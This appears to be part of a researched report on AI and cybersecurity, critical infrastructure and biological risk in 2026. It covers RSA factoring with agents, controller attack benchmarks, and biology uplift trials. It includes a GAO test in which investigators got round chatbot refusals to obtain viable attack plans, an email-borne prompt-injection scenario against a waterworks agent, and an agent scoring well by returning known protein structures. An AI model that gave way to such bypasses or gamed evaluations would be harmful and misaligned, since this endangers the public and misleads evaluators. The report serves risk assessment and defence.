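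Researchers measure progress in factoring on a set of challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits. "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reported that Lu had used Cognition's agent Devin and Weis had used Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, which are also used to train AI, and used machines that were otherwise idle. An early report in Scientific American said Lu had seemingly used no AI, though it noted conflicting accounts from Devin.

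This method is still far from breaking keys of the usual size. Cook calculated in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit key gives about 74 bits of security, so breaking it takes about 2⁷⁴ steps. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, gives about 112 bits, so breaking one would take roughly 275 billion (2³⁸) times as much work.

Weis warned that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Some old equipment may still rely on keys of that length. The agents supplied engineering skill and needed no new mathematics. As in the espionage campaign, AI reduced the labour of using methods that people already had.

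### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned business leaders on 22 June 2026 that AI was already making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. They expected it to improve defence too, but only "over time".

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies gave conventional advice. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, success would come from "getting the basics right" and acting quickly rather than from owning the most tools. The agencies also wanted senior managers to treat security as part of running the business. They warned that those who delayed risked "growing operational and strategic disadvantage", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*.

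CyberScoop read the forecast to mean that advanced hacking abilities would spread within the year. That has held up well, since anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro by November. The emphasis on basics also looks sound, because the attacks behind that autumn's rise in Britain exploited weaknesses that were already known.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Much of the argument is about speed. When a software maker publishes a repair, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can then try to exploit it on any computer whose owner has not yet installed the repair:

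days exposed = days to install the repair − days to build a working attack

Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install repairs and attackers need 20 days to build an attack. The organisation is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure rises to 28 days, even though the organisation is no slower. To get back to 10 days, it would have to install repairs within 12 days.

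Mythos's clearest advance is in writing exploits, which therefore helps attackers most where owners are slow to repair flaws. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. AI can help by finding the flaw and drafting a repair, but someone still has to check that the repair doesn't break anything, and often has to restart a system that other people are using.

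Defenders have better prospects in finding flaws, because a software maker can search and repair its code before anyone else sees it. The curl result gives this view some support, since it suggests that even a much stronger model may find little in a program that several AI tools have already searched thoroughly. But curl is only one program, and few others get such careful attention.

Defenders also have to be very thorough. If a program has 100 serious flaws, its maker repairs 80, and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each of the rest, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the maker repairs 98, the chance is still 51%. These numbers are invented and treat each flaw as independent, but they show why many repairs can bring little safety until few flaws are left. A second layer of protection helps because an attacker then needs more than one flaw.

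Repairs do not stop an attack that relies on deceiving people, as the one on Binance did. Segal's remedies, neither of which requires a better AI model than the attacker's, were to run unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards, and to promise employees that they would not be punished for reporting a mistake made while job hunting.

Published tests measure how well AI can break into systems far more often than they measure how much it helps defenders. Only one of the benchmarks that Epoch AI collected was explicitly about defence, and it tested whether models could turn reports about hackers into rules for detecting them. Defenders do use AI in practice. Anthropic, for example, relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence from the espionage campaign.

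Some people argue that defenders have at least a temporary lead, because developers give them the best models first. The early users of Mythos Preview were mainly a few large technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. They had about seven months from its announcement on 7 April 2026 before anyone could download a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. That was long enough to repair much widely used software. But a small hospital benefited only if its suppliers were among those searching for flaws, and after it had installed their repairs.

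The lead is least useful to owners of old systems that nobody can repair. The maker may have closed or stopped issuing updates, or the owner may be unable to switch a machine off long enough to install one. For these systems, the number of days to install the repair in the formula above has no limit, and every improvement in the attackers' tools adds to the danger. Owners can disconnect such a system from other networks, restrict who can reach it, or replace it. Replacement is the most reliable option, but it can take years, much longer than the lead that restricted access has provided so far.

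## What does AI change for power grids, water and other critical infrastructure?

Power stations, waterworks and factories contain many of the machines that owners cannot quickly repair, and their controllers may stay in service for decades. AI has made it easier for intruders to find this equipment and write software that communicates with it. But in the documented cases from 2025 and 2026, no intruder known to have used AI caused a physical effect such as a power cut. Operators are also installing AI in their own plants, where it can cause problems even without an attacker.

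### Why breaking in is not enough

An intruder who takes over a power company's email server can read messages and lock out staff, but the turbines keep turning because they take their commands from programmable logic controllers, usually on a separate network. A controller runs a short, repeating cycle in which it reads the sensors, calculates a response from its program and the operators' settings, and sends commands to the machinery. The next cycle's readings show how the machinery responded.

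This cycle can undo an attack. If an intruder changes a stored value to open a valve, the program may recalculate that value moments later and close the valve again. The intruder may also have changed a value that has nothing to do with the valve. Controllers differ, so the same pump command may be a named item on one and a numbered register on another. Many plants also have a separate safety system that shuts a machine down if its pressure, speed or temperature passes a limit. This protects the equipment and the people near it, but not the supply, because a turbine that has shut down produces no electricity.

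Skilled attackers have overcome such obstacles. Years before today's AI models, Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and Triton interfered with the safety system of a petrochemical plant. Most attackers know much less. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the few who reach the machinery differ mainly in whether they understand it well enough to break it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky described many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

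Clumsy attacks can still do damage. In July 2026, water utilities in at least seven American states reported incidents to the FBI and the EPA. Hackers had changed the passwords and network addresses of internet-connected controllers, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the effects included loss of pressure and flooding.

Staff limited the damage in Minnesota. In Braham, they noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The city's water tower usually holds enough water for two days. In Plymouth, hackers had compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, so staff disconnected the controllers from the mobile network and ran the equipment by hand. Power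 grid operators have less time to respond, because a grid stores little electricity and has to match supply to demand from one second to the next.

An attack through the office network therefore has to succeed at several stages:

chance of a physical effect = chance of entering the office network × chance of reaching the controls from there × chance of disrupting the process × chance that staff do not stop it in time

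With invented figures of 50%, 10%, 30% and 50%, the chance of completing all four stages is 0.75%. If AI triples the chance of reaching the controls, the overall chance rises to 2.25%. But if the controller is directly accessible from the internet, the intruder can skip the first two stages, and the overall chance rises to 15%. In this example, the exposed controller raises the risk much more than AI does.

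### Where AI narrows the gap

Some earlier researchers expected machine learning to help mainly experts. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's CSET, argued that modelling an industrial process would help advanced attackers fail less often but would not improve less sophisticated attackers' operations. Language models have weakened that argument because they can explain equipment to someone who has never seen it. In the Monterrey case, Dragos found that Claude recognised the link to the plant within hours of gaining access to the office network, although nobody had given it any background on industrial systems.

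AI also helps people write software for particular controllers. The hackers who used AI-generated scripts against Siemens equipment in 2026 drew on public information and free programming libraries, and disguised their tools as ordinary monitoring software. In their warning, the NSA and its partner agencies listed energy, water, chemicals and food among the most targeted sectors. According to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, Siemens responded that the warning described no new flaws in its controllers, only new ways of exploiting poor configuration or insecure operation. Owners can correct both problems without waiting for the manufacturer.

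Harder technical work may still need an expert. The security company Forescout had a working attack on one industrial controller and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar controller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually crashed the second controller but struggled to run its own code on it. The researchers got further with Claude Opus 4.6, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI still needed a researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how". Crashing a controller can matter more than crashing a web browser, because it may stop a pump.

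The most direct evidence on physical effects comes from *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which connected four real commercial controllers to computer simulations of four industrial processes. AI agents received network access to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful goal. They had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of its values affected the process. Scoring relied on records that the agents could not see or alter, not on their own claims of success.

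The researchers made 240 runs with models from five families:

| How far the agent got | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never read valid data from the controller | 98 | 41% |
| Read data, but never changed a value that affected the process | 5 | 2% |
| Changed such a value, but did not achieve and sustain the goal | 62 | 26% |
| Achieved and sustained the harmful goal | 75 | 31% |

Of the 142 agents that read data, 137 went on to change a value that mattered, and 75 of those sustained the effect. The main obstacle was therefore learning to communicate with the controller. Agents succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process, so the result does not depend on one weak product.

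Agents also did better with more information about the process. Among those that had changed a relevant value, 44% achieved the goal with a limited view and 64% with a fuller one. So even an intruder who can only read plant data gains something useful. The American agencies suspected that the hackers scouting Siemens controllers were using read access to prepare for later attacks.

These agents started with access to the controller, so the 31% applies only to the third stage of the formula above. The processes were simplified simulations. A real plant would also have a crew and often independent safety equipment. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that industrial equipment is safe because few people understand it.

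UK AISI's industrial test range, Cooling Tower, covers more of the attack route. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the range's IT sections, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed both the IT and industrial sections in 3 of 10 attempts.

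That makes progress in ordinary hacking relevant to power and water. The models that broke into the Zero Energy network in December would probably have much less difficulty with Cooling Tower's office sections than Mythos Preview did, though Zero Energy simulated a research company, not a plant. Cooling Tower had no defenders, and AISI said in May that it was developing ranges with active defences.

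### What intruders have achieved so far

The documented cases look less alarming than the experiments.

| Case | Use of AI | What the intruders attempted | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Extensive | Stealing data from about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers | None reported |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Extensive | Guessing the password of a server linked to plant equipment | None, because the attempt failed |
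| US water systems, July 2026 | None reported | Locking operators out of their controllers | Loss of pressure, flooding and a plant shutdown |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | AI-generated scripts | Scouting and preparation, including reading and changing stored data | None reported |

The only physical effects came from attacks with no reported use of AI. The hackers may still have used it, but poorly protected equipment was enough for the attacks to succeed. Dragos has said that it does not see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that some public discussion has exaggerated the danger.

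The failed attempt in Monterrey offers limited reassurance, because a password stopped the intruder and another utility might have left the manufacturer's default in place. Dragos advised operators to keep using firewalls, separate networks and strong passwords, but also to monitor their control networks so that they can respond when those measures fail.

### The GAO's test of four chatbots

Attackers can also damage infrastructure without hacking it. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested whether popular chatbots would help plan violent attacks. It published the results in November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

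Investigators chose the four most-used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, including targets and methods. Both grid plans described physical attacks on substations and involved no hacking.

Each platform took less than 12 hours. Each also refused a request, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but investigators got round these safeguards with well-known techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the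 test.

GAO's test is good evidence that the safeguards in place that spring could fail against a determined user. It doesn't show which company's safeguards were weakest, because GAO tested each platform only once and didn't disclose which platform gave which answer. Even if all four platforms were equally easy to misuse, four successes in four tests are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40%.

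GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new", but said the AI platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The test also can't show whether AI merely saved time or gave users an ability they would otherwise have lacked, because GAO reported no comparison with people who had only a search engine.

To cause a blackout, attackers with a viable plan would still need weapons, the nerve to use them and a target whose loss the grid could not offset by rerouting power. The test nonetheless shows a gap in official testing, because a model could score zero on every hacking benchmark and still help someone plan an attack on a substation.

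### When the operator installs the AI

Utilities and factories use AI to forecast demand, spot failing equipment and detect intruders. These systems can fail in ways that tests for misuse would not detect.

The simplest kind of failure is a mistake by the AI. Suppose that for years a grid company's AI has usually predicted the next day's peak demand to within 200 megawatts, and the company keeps 500 megawatts of spare generation ready. A heatwave unlike any in the training data then pushes demand 800 megawatts above the forecast, leaving the company 300 megawatts short. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the AI will forecast on the rare days when errors matter most.

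An attacker can also manipulate the data an AI system receives. CSET warned that false sensor readings could make an industrial system adjust itself in ways that damage its equipment or products, and that similar methods could hide an attack in progress. The operator's own software gives the harmful command, so the intruder doesn't need to control the machine. Attackers can also deceive AI tools that detect intruders. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey of the field, discusses how they do this and how AI improves on older detection methods.

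The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built the Mjölnir AI Testbed to test for this weakness. Energy companies can upload their models to see how well the models withstand different attacks and how a successful attack would affect the energy system. The results show how a model performs in a particular job, so they are more useful to a grid operator than a general score for the chatbot it came from.

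Shared suppliers also make it more likely that many utilities will fail at once. Suppose ten utilities each use a different forecasting system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is almost no chance that all ten systems will fail in the same year, but if the utilities all use the same system, that chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same either way, but simultaneous failures are worse because neighbouring utilities usually help each other in an emergency, and they can't if they are all in trouble.

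The fault may also start further back in the supply chain. FedScoop noted that OpenAI had a "near miss" after attackers infected a popular open-source software library. A utility could unknowingly depend on the library through its AI supplier.

AI agents increase the risk because they can act as well as advise. Meserole recommended giving an agent only the abilities its task requires. He warned most about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A waterworks agent that reads incoming email, searches plant drawings and sends messages has all three, so an attacker might get the drawings by emailing it malicious instructions. Splitting the work between agents reduces that risk but makes them less convenient to use.

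### What official guidance tells operators

American guidance began with general principles. In November 2024, seven months after its safety guidelines, the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework on AI in critical infrastructure. It divided responsibility among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and government, but set no standard that a model or plant had to meet.

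The department had more trouble measuring risk. Biden's 2023 order required the agencies responsible for each sector to assess the risks of AI. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) found that the template the department gave them, even after a revision, did not fully explain how to identify risks or judge how likely they were. The next assessments were due in January 2025, the month Trump rescinded the order.

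In December 2025, CISA, Australia's signals intelligence agency and partners in several other countries published more practical advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies told operators to understand AI's particular weaknesses, use it only where it has a clear benefit, decide who is accountable for it, and keep people able to oversee and override it. They advised against letting language models make safety decisions, and preferred designs in which a plant sends data out to an AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant.

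That last recommendation limits damage from many causes. If the AI can only receive data, a wrong answer, a manipulated reading or a compromised supplier may mislead an engineer but cannot directly move a valve. The operator gives up some speed and automation in return.

NIST's draft *Cyber AI Profile*, also from December 2025, is cybersecurity guidance on protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It applies to organisations of every kind, so a utility still has to work out how to apply it to equipment such as pumps. Meserole also pointed to newer NIST work on the security of AI agents, which will matter more as operators move from systems that make forecasts to systems that take action.

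### Why small operators are the weak point

Most of this guidance is useful only if a utility has staff with time to read it. A $100,000-a-year security engineer would cost Plymouth about $1.25 per resident and Braham about $59. Small utilities therefore tend to rely on outside contractors, who often need remote access to the equipment. The American agencies warned that owners may not realise these arrangements leave their controllers exposed.

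The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, similarly pointed to small utilities after the Minnesota attacks, saying they have few security staff and leave industrial equipment accessible from the internet. Experts cited in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) said funding was not keeping pace with the threat.

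Rural hospitals have similar budgets but less time to recover from an outage, because they can't store emergency care the way a town's water tower stores two days of water. Staff can return to paper records, but without a scanner or laboratory system they may have to send patients elsewhere. The next hospital may be an hour away, so a short outage that would be a nuisance in a large city could be dangerous.

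Better AI tools will help these operators only if someone can act on the results. Executive Order 14409 proposes help for local utilities and rural hospitals, but a utility with one part-time technician can do little with a list of 200 flaws. Disconnecting controllers from the internet, changing default passwords, keeping backups and practising manual operation would protect such a utility whether or not attackers use AI.

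Physical protection such as a mechanical relief valve has the further advantage of working the same way however good the attacker's software becomes. Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Energy Department, argued after the release of Mythos that defenders can stay ahead by digital means alone for only so long. Small operators may also find physical devices easier to maintain than a security system that needs constant attention, though a valve that prevents an explosion won't prevent an interruption to the water supply.

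### Why there is no infrastructure score

Developers and governments can compare models on hacking tests, but they have no agreed score for the danger a model poses to infrastructure, partly because that danger depends on the plant as much as on the model. The same agent might shut down a waterworks with an exposed controller but fail at one with separate networks and an alert crew.

A single score would also have to combine unrelated abilities. Cooling Tower and PLCBench test hacking, the GAO test concerned physical attacks, and Mjölnir tests whether AI inside the energy system can withstand manipulation. A model could do well on one and badly on another, and there is no obvious way to average the results.

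Testers would also have to agree on what counts as harm. Ten minutes without power for a million people is hard to compare with a week without water for 1,700, even before estimating injuries. The EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents apply only after the harm has happened. Realistic tests are expensive, and operators are reluctant to publish the plant details that would make simulations more accurate.

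A more workable approach is to measure the model and the plant separately. Developers and government testers could report how far a model gets at each stage of an attack, as Zhou and colleagues did. Operators could then estimate what an intruder with those abilities could do at their own site, and how long they could keep the service running by hand. Small operators would need help with these estimates, because the plants that most need them often have nobody to make them.

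## How is biological risk tested, and what have the experiments shown?

Nobody can directly test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, because that would mean letting people try. Testers instead measure parts of the problem, such as how well a model answers questions about viruses or whether it helps beginners do better at a harmless laboratory exercise. On written tests, the best models now outperform most specialists. In the largest public laboratory trial, held in summer 2025, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those without it, but so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit.

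### Why the tests are indirect

Biological testing has no equivalent of the simulated computer network, in which a model can carry out a real intrusion on a small scale. A laboratory can replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one, but testers must then assume that success with the harmless organism would carry over to the dangerous one. They also can't observe whether a real group would find the money and people it needed, or give up after its first failures.

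AISI withholds the details of its riskiest biological tests to prevent misuse, because a good test question could show an attacker what to ask. This makes the evidence harder to judge, since outside scientists can't check whether the questions measure danger well.

Public research on biological risk from AI is young. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review by researchers from universities and AI companies, described the studies available at the end of 2024 as nascent and often speculative. Controlled experiments with people have since addressed part of that criticism.

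### From exam questions to attack plans

The cheapest test is a set of knowledge questions. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry, covering subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Human experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best one scored roughly 61% in biology, about 1.6 times the experts' score. A user of such a model can get answers that would otherwise take years of training, but may not know which questions to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

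Troubleshooting tests are closer to laboratory work. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, test-takers read about problems with experiments and choose which of several statements about them are correct. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. This was more worrying than a good exam result because such practical advice is hard to find in a textbook. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues or repeat the experiment, as they could in a real laboratory.

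AISI's troubleshooting questions gave a similar result. Experts scored 44% in biology, and the best models scored about 83%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts at diagnosing problems from photographs. A high score shows that a model gives good advice when someone describes the problem well, but a beginner may not notice the problem or may leave out the detail that matters.

Newer tests leave more of that work to the model. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real research projects, each ending just before the scientists decided what to do next, and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. They did better with a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have lacked judgement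 about what mattered rather than knowledge. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between their scores mean little. OpenAI built a 100-task test from routine laboratory data for a similar reason. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results.

In planning studies, people write out a whole procedure, which experts or another AI model then grade. Early results were reassuring. In an exercise that the research organisation RAND published in January 2024, teams with a chatbot wrote attack plans that were not significantly better than those of teams with only the internet. Later models helped more. When AISI asked non-experts to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure, those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval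 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible one, compared with those using only the internet.

The 4.7 figure compares odds, which are successes divided by failures, so the ratio between the two groups' success rates is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, their odds would have been one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives the AI group a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

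AISI scores such plans out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. It has checked some AI-written plans in a laboratory, so the scores have a basis in practice. But a feasible plan is one that could work if someone competent carried it out, and it doesn't show that the person who wrote it with AI could do so.

### The laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study of how AI models affect novices' performance. The research organisation Active Site ran it for eight weeks in 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet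 alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to use. The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

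The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6 (95% confidence interval).

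Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because the work proved much harder than expected, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing.

The other measures mostly favoured AI:

- In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.
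- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers chose that combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests a modest benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* took a similar view and noted that many experts had expected a larger effect.

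In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack would be, because participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks, have more experience or use a better model. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Why the written and practical results differ

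A study of computer-based tasks seems to contradict the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests and found that they were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it, while the other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, each worked only with AI or only without it.

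| Study | What people did | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| AISI | Wrote a laboratory plan | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Hong and colleagues, main result | Completed three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely to finish | 0.24 to 2.62 |
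| Hong and colleagues, combined estimate | Attempted a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely to succeed | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The tasks explain the difference between Zhang's and Hong's results better than the age of the models does. Model age can't explain much of it, because participants in both studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A correct answer from the model can complete a task on a computer, but in a laboratory the user still has to act on it, often over several days, and one contaminated dish can ruin the work.

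The results also depend on how researchers measure success. Zhang and colleagues gave credit across many separate problems, while Hong's main measure required success at three tasks. To use invented numbers, if AI raised the chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4% to 12.5%. In a trial the size of Hong's, about five people would finish without AI and ten with it, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

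In the computer study, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests where the researchers could compare them, but the experts had at most half an hour per question, which weakens the comparison. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some novices probably ignored good answers or asked poor questions. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice.

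AISI also reported that novices with an AI model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate or comparison group with that statement, so the finding shows that success is possible but not how much AI contributed. Heavy use may also partly reflect persistence, and persistent people might do better with any source of help. In Hong's trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

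### Can AI teach hands-on skill?

The most common explanation for the weak laboratory results is *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An experienced scientist can often tell at a glance through a microscope that cells are unhealthy, but a written description may not be enough for someone who has never seen unhealthy cells. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, started from the view that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

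Some results from Hong's trial support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps. Participants with AI also thought it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

Growing cells turned out to be one of the easier tasks, although it was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to do it without a teacher or an AI model. Assembling DNA was much harder. That task began with choosing the right pieces from a supplied set, a puzzle that participants could have solved on a computer.

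In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, and found that poor hands-on skill explained fewer of the failures than the original analysis had suggested. In that analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right pieces, and only 12 had then assembled them correctly, a success rate of 21%. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from that group, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%.

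The models had often given bad advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes and gave better answers to badly written questions. They therefore expect a larger benefit in future trials.

The reanalysis weakens but doesn't eliminate the case that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Seventeen of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed. The 29 may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% success rate suggests. Only another laboratory trial could measure whether better answers from newer models lead people to do better work.

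The 2025 result is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. The study fairly tested what untrained people could do with the AI available that summer, but models have since improved at the part of the work where their mistakes did the most harm. None of these laboratory studies tested trained scientists, who would be better at spotting bad advice and already have much of the hands-on skill.

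### Specialised biological design models

Besides chatbots, the AI systems that matter here include models trained mainly on biological data, which scientists use to predict a protein's shape or design a new molecule. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how biosecurity specialists used to divide the risks between the two types. Under that division, general language models "raise the floor" by making knowledge available to novices, while specialised models "raise the ceiling" on what experts can do.

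Experiments with novices are a poor way to test specialised models, because few novices could use them. A more useful test would compare what trained scientists can design with and without a model, but researchers can't safely make a dangerous design to see whether it works. Testers therefore measure performance on harmless proteins or known data.

Specialised models are also far less likely to have safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95% of frontier language models but on only 1.4% of other biological models. Most of the specialised models probably pose little danger, so the gap is less alarming than it looks, but developers of the few dangerous ones have no established practice to follow.

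The distinction between floor and ceiling is also breaking down, because AI agents can now operate specialised software for their users. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* warned that an agent combined with a biological model may have abilities that testers would miss if they examined the two separately. An agent might also build the specialised model.

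#### Can coding agents rebuild a restricted tool?

Some developers keep a biological model private and let only approved users run it. This works only if outsiders can't easily recreate the model from its published description. AISI and SecureBio tested whether outsiders could do this and published the results in October 2026.

Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, gave coding agents 12 hours, one graphics processor and the data they needed to train a model. The agents had no internet access. They received either the summary of a scientific paper or the whole paper, and had to build a tool that did one of the jobs it described. The researchers then compared its score with that of the original:

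| Tool | Job tested | Average score with the full paper, as a share of the original's | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private molecule-design tool | Generating valid molecules | 99% to 101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | Designing a protein sequence to fit a given shape | 77% to 110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generating new protein shapes | 0% to 23%, without the agent that copied known shapes | $31 |

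The ranges cover results from different agents. Claude Opus 5 did best at rebuilding ProteinMPNN, but the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached 92% of the original's score. Developers of closed models therefore could not prevent this kind of rebuilding just by making their own agents refuse.

None of the agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol got a high score by returning known protein structures instead of building a model that could generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its best attempt, but nearly all its proteins lacked a common structural feature. The time limit may partly explain these failures, since the original developers' training code scored zero after 12 hours on the same hardware.

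A score above 100% doesn't mean that an agent built a better tool. The agents optimized for the measure being scored, while the original developers had wider aims. The test also covered only one job for each tool. For example, RFdiffusion3 can also design proteins that fit around other molecules, but the test didn't include that.

The agents may also have relied on memory, since ProteinMPNN's code has been public since 2022 and could have been in their training data. An AI judge found signs of remembered details in 17 of 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of 24 attempts to rebuild the private tool. The private tool's result is therefore better evidence that agents can rebuild a tool without remembering its code, although that task was also the easiest.

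UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tested whether agents could recreate tools such as ProteinMPNN. For ProteinMPNN, agents reached 92% of the original score on average with the full paper and 85% with only the summary, so keeping the paper's details secret would not have helped much. Training data may be a better thing to protect, because the researchers had supplied it and an agent without it would have had to find or create its own. The institute warned that rebuilding tools from limited public information could undermine restrictions on access.

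#### Leaving dangerous data out of training

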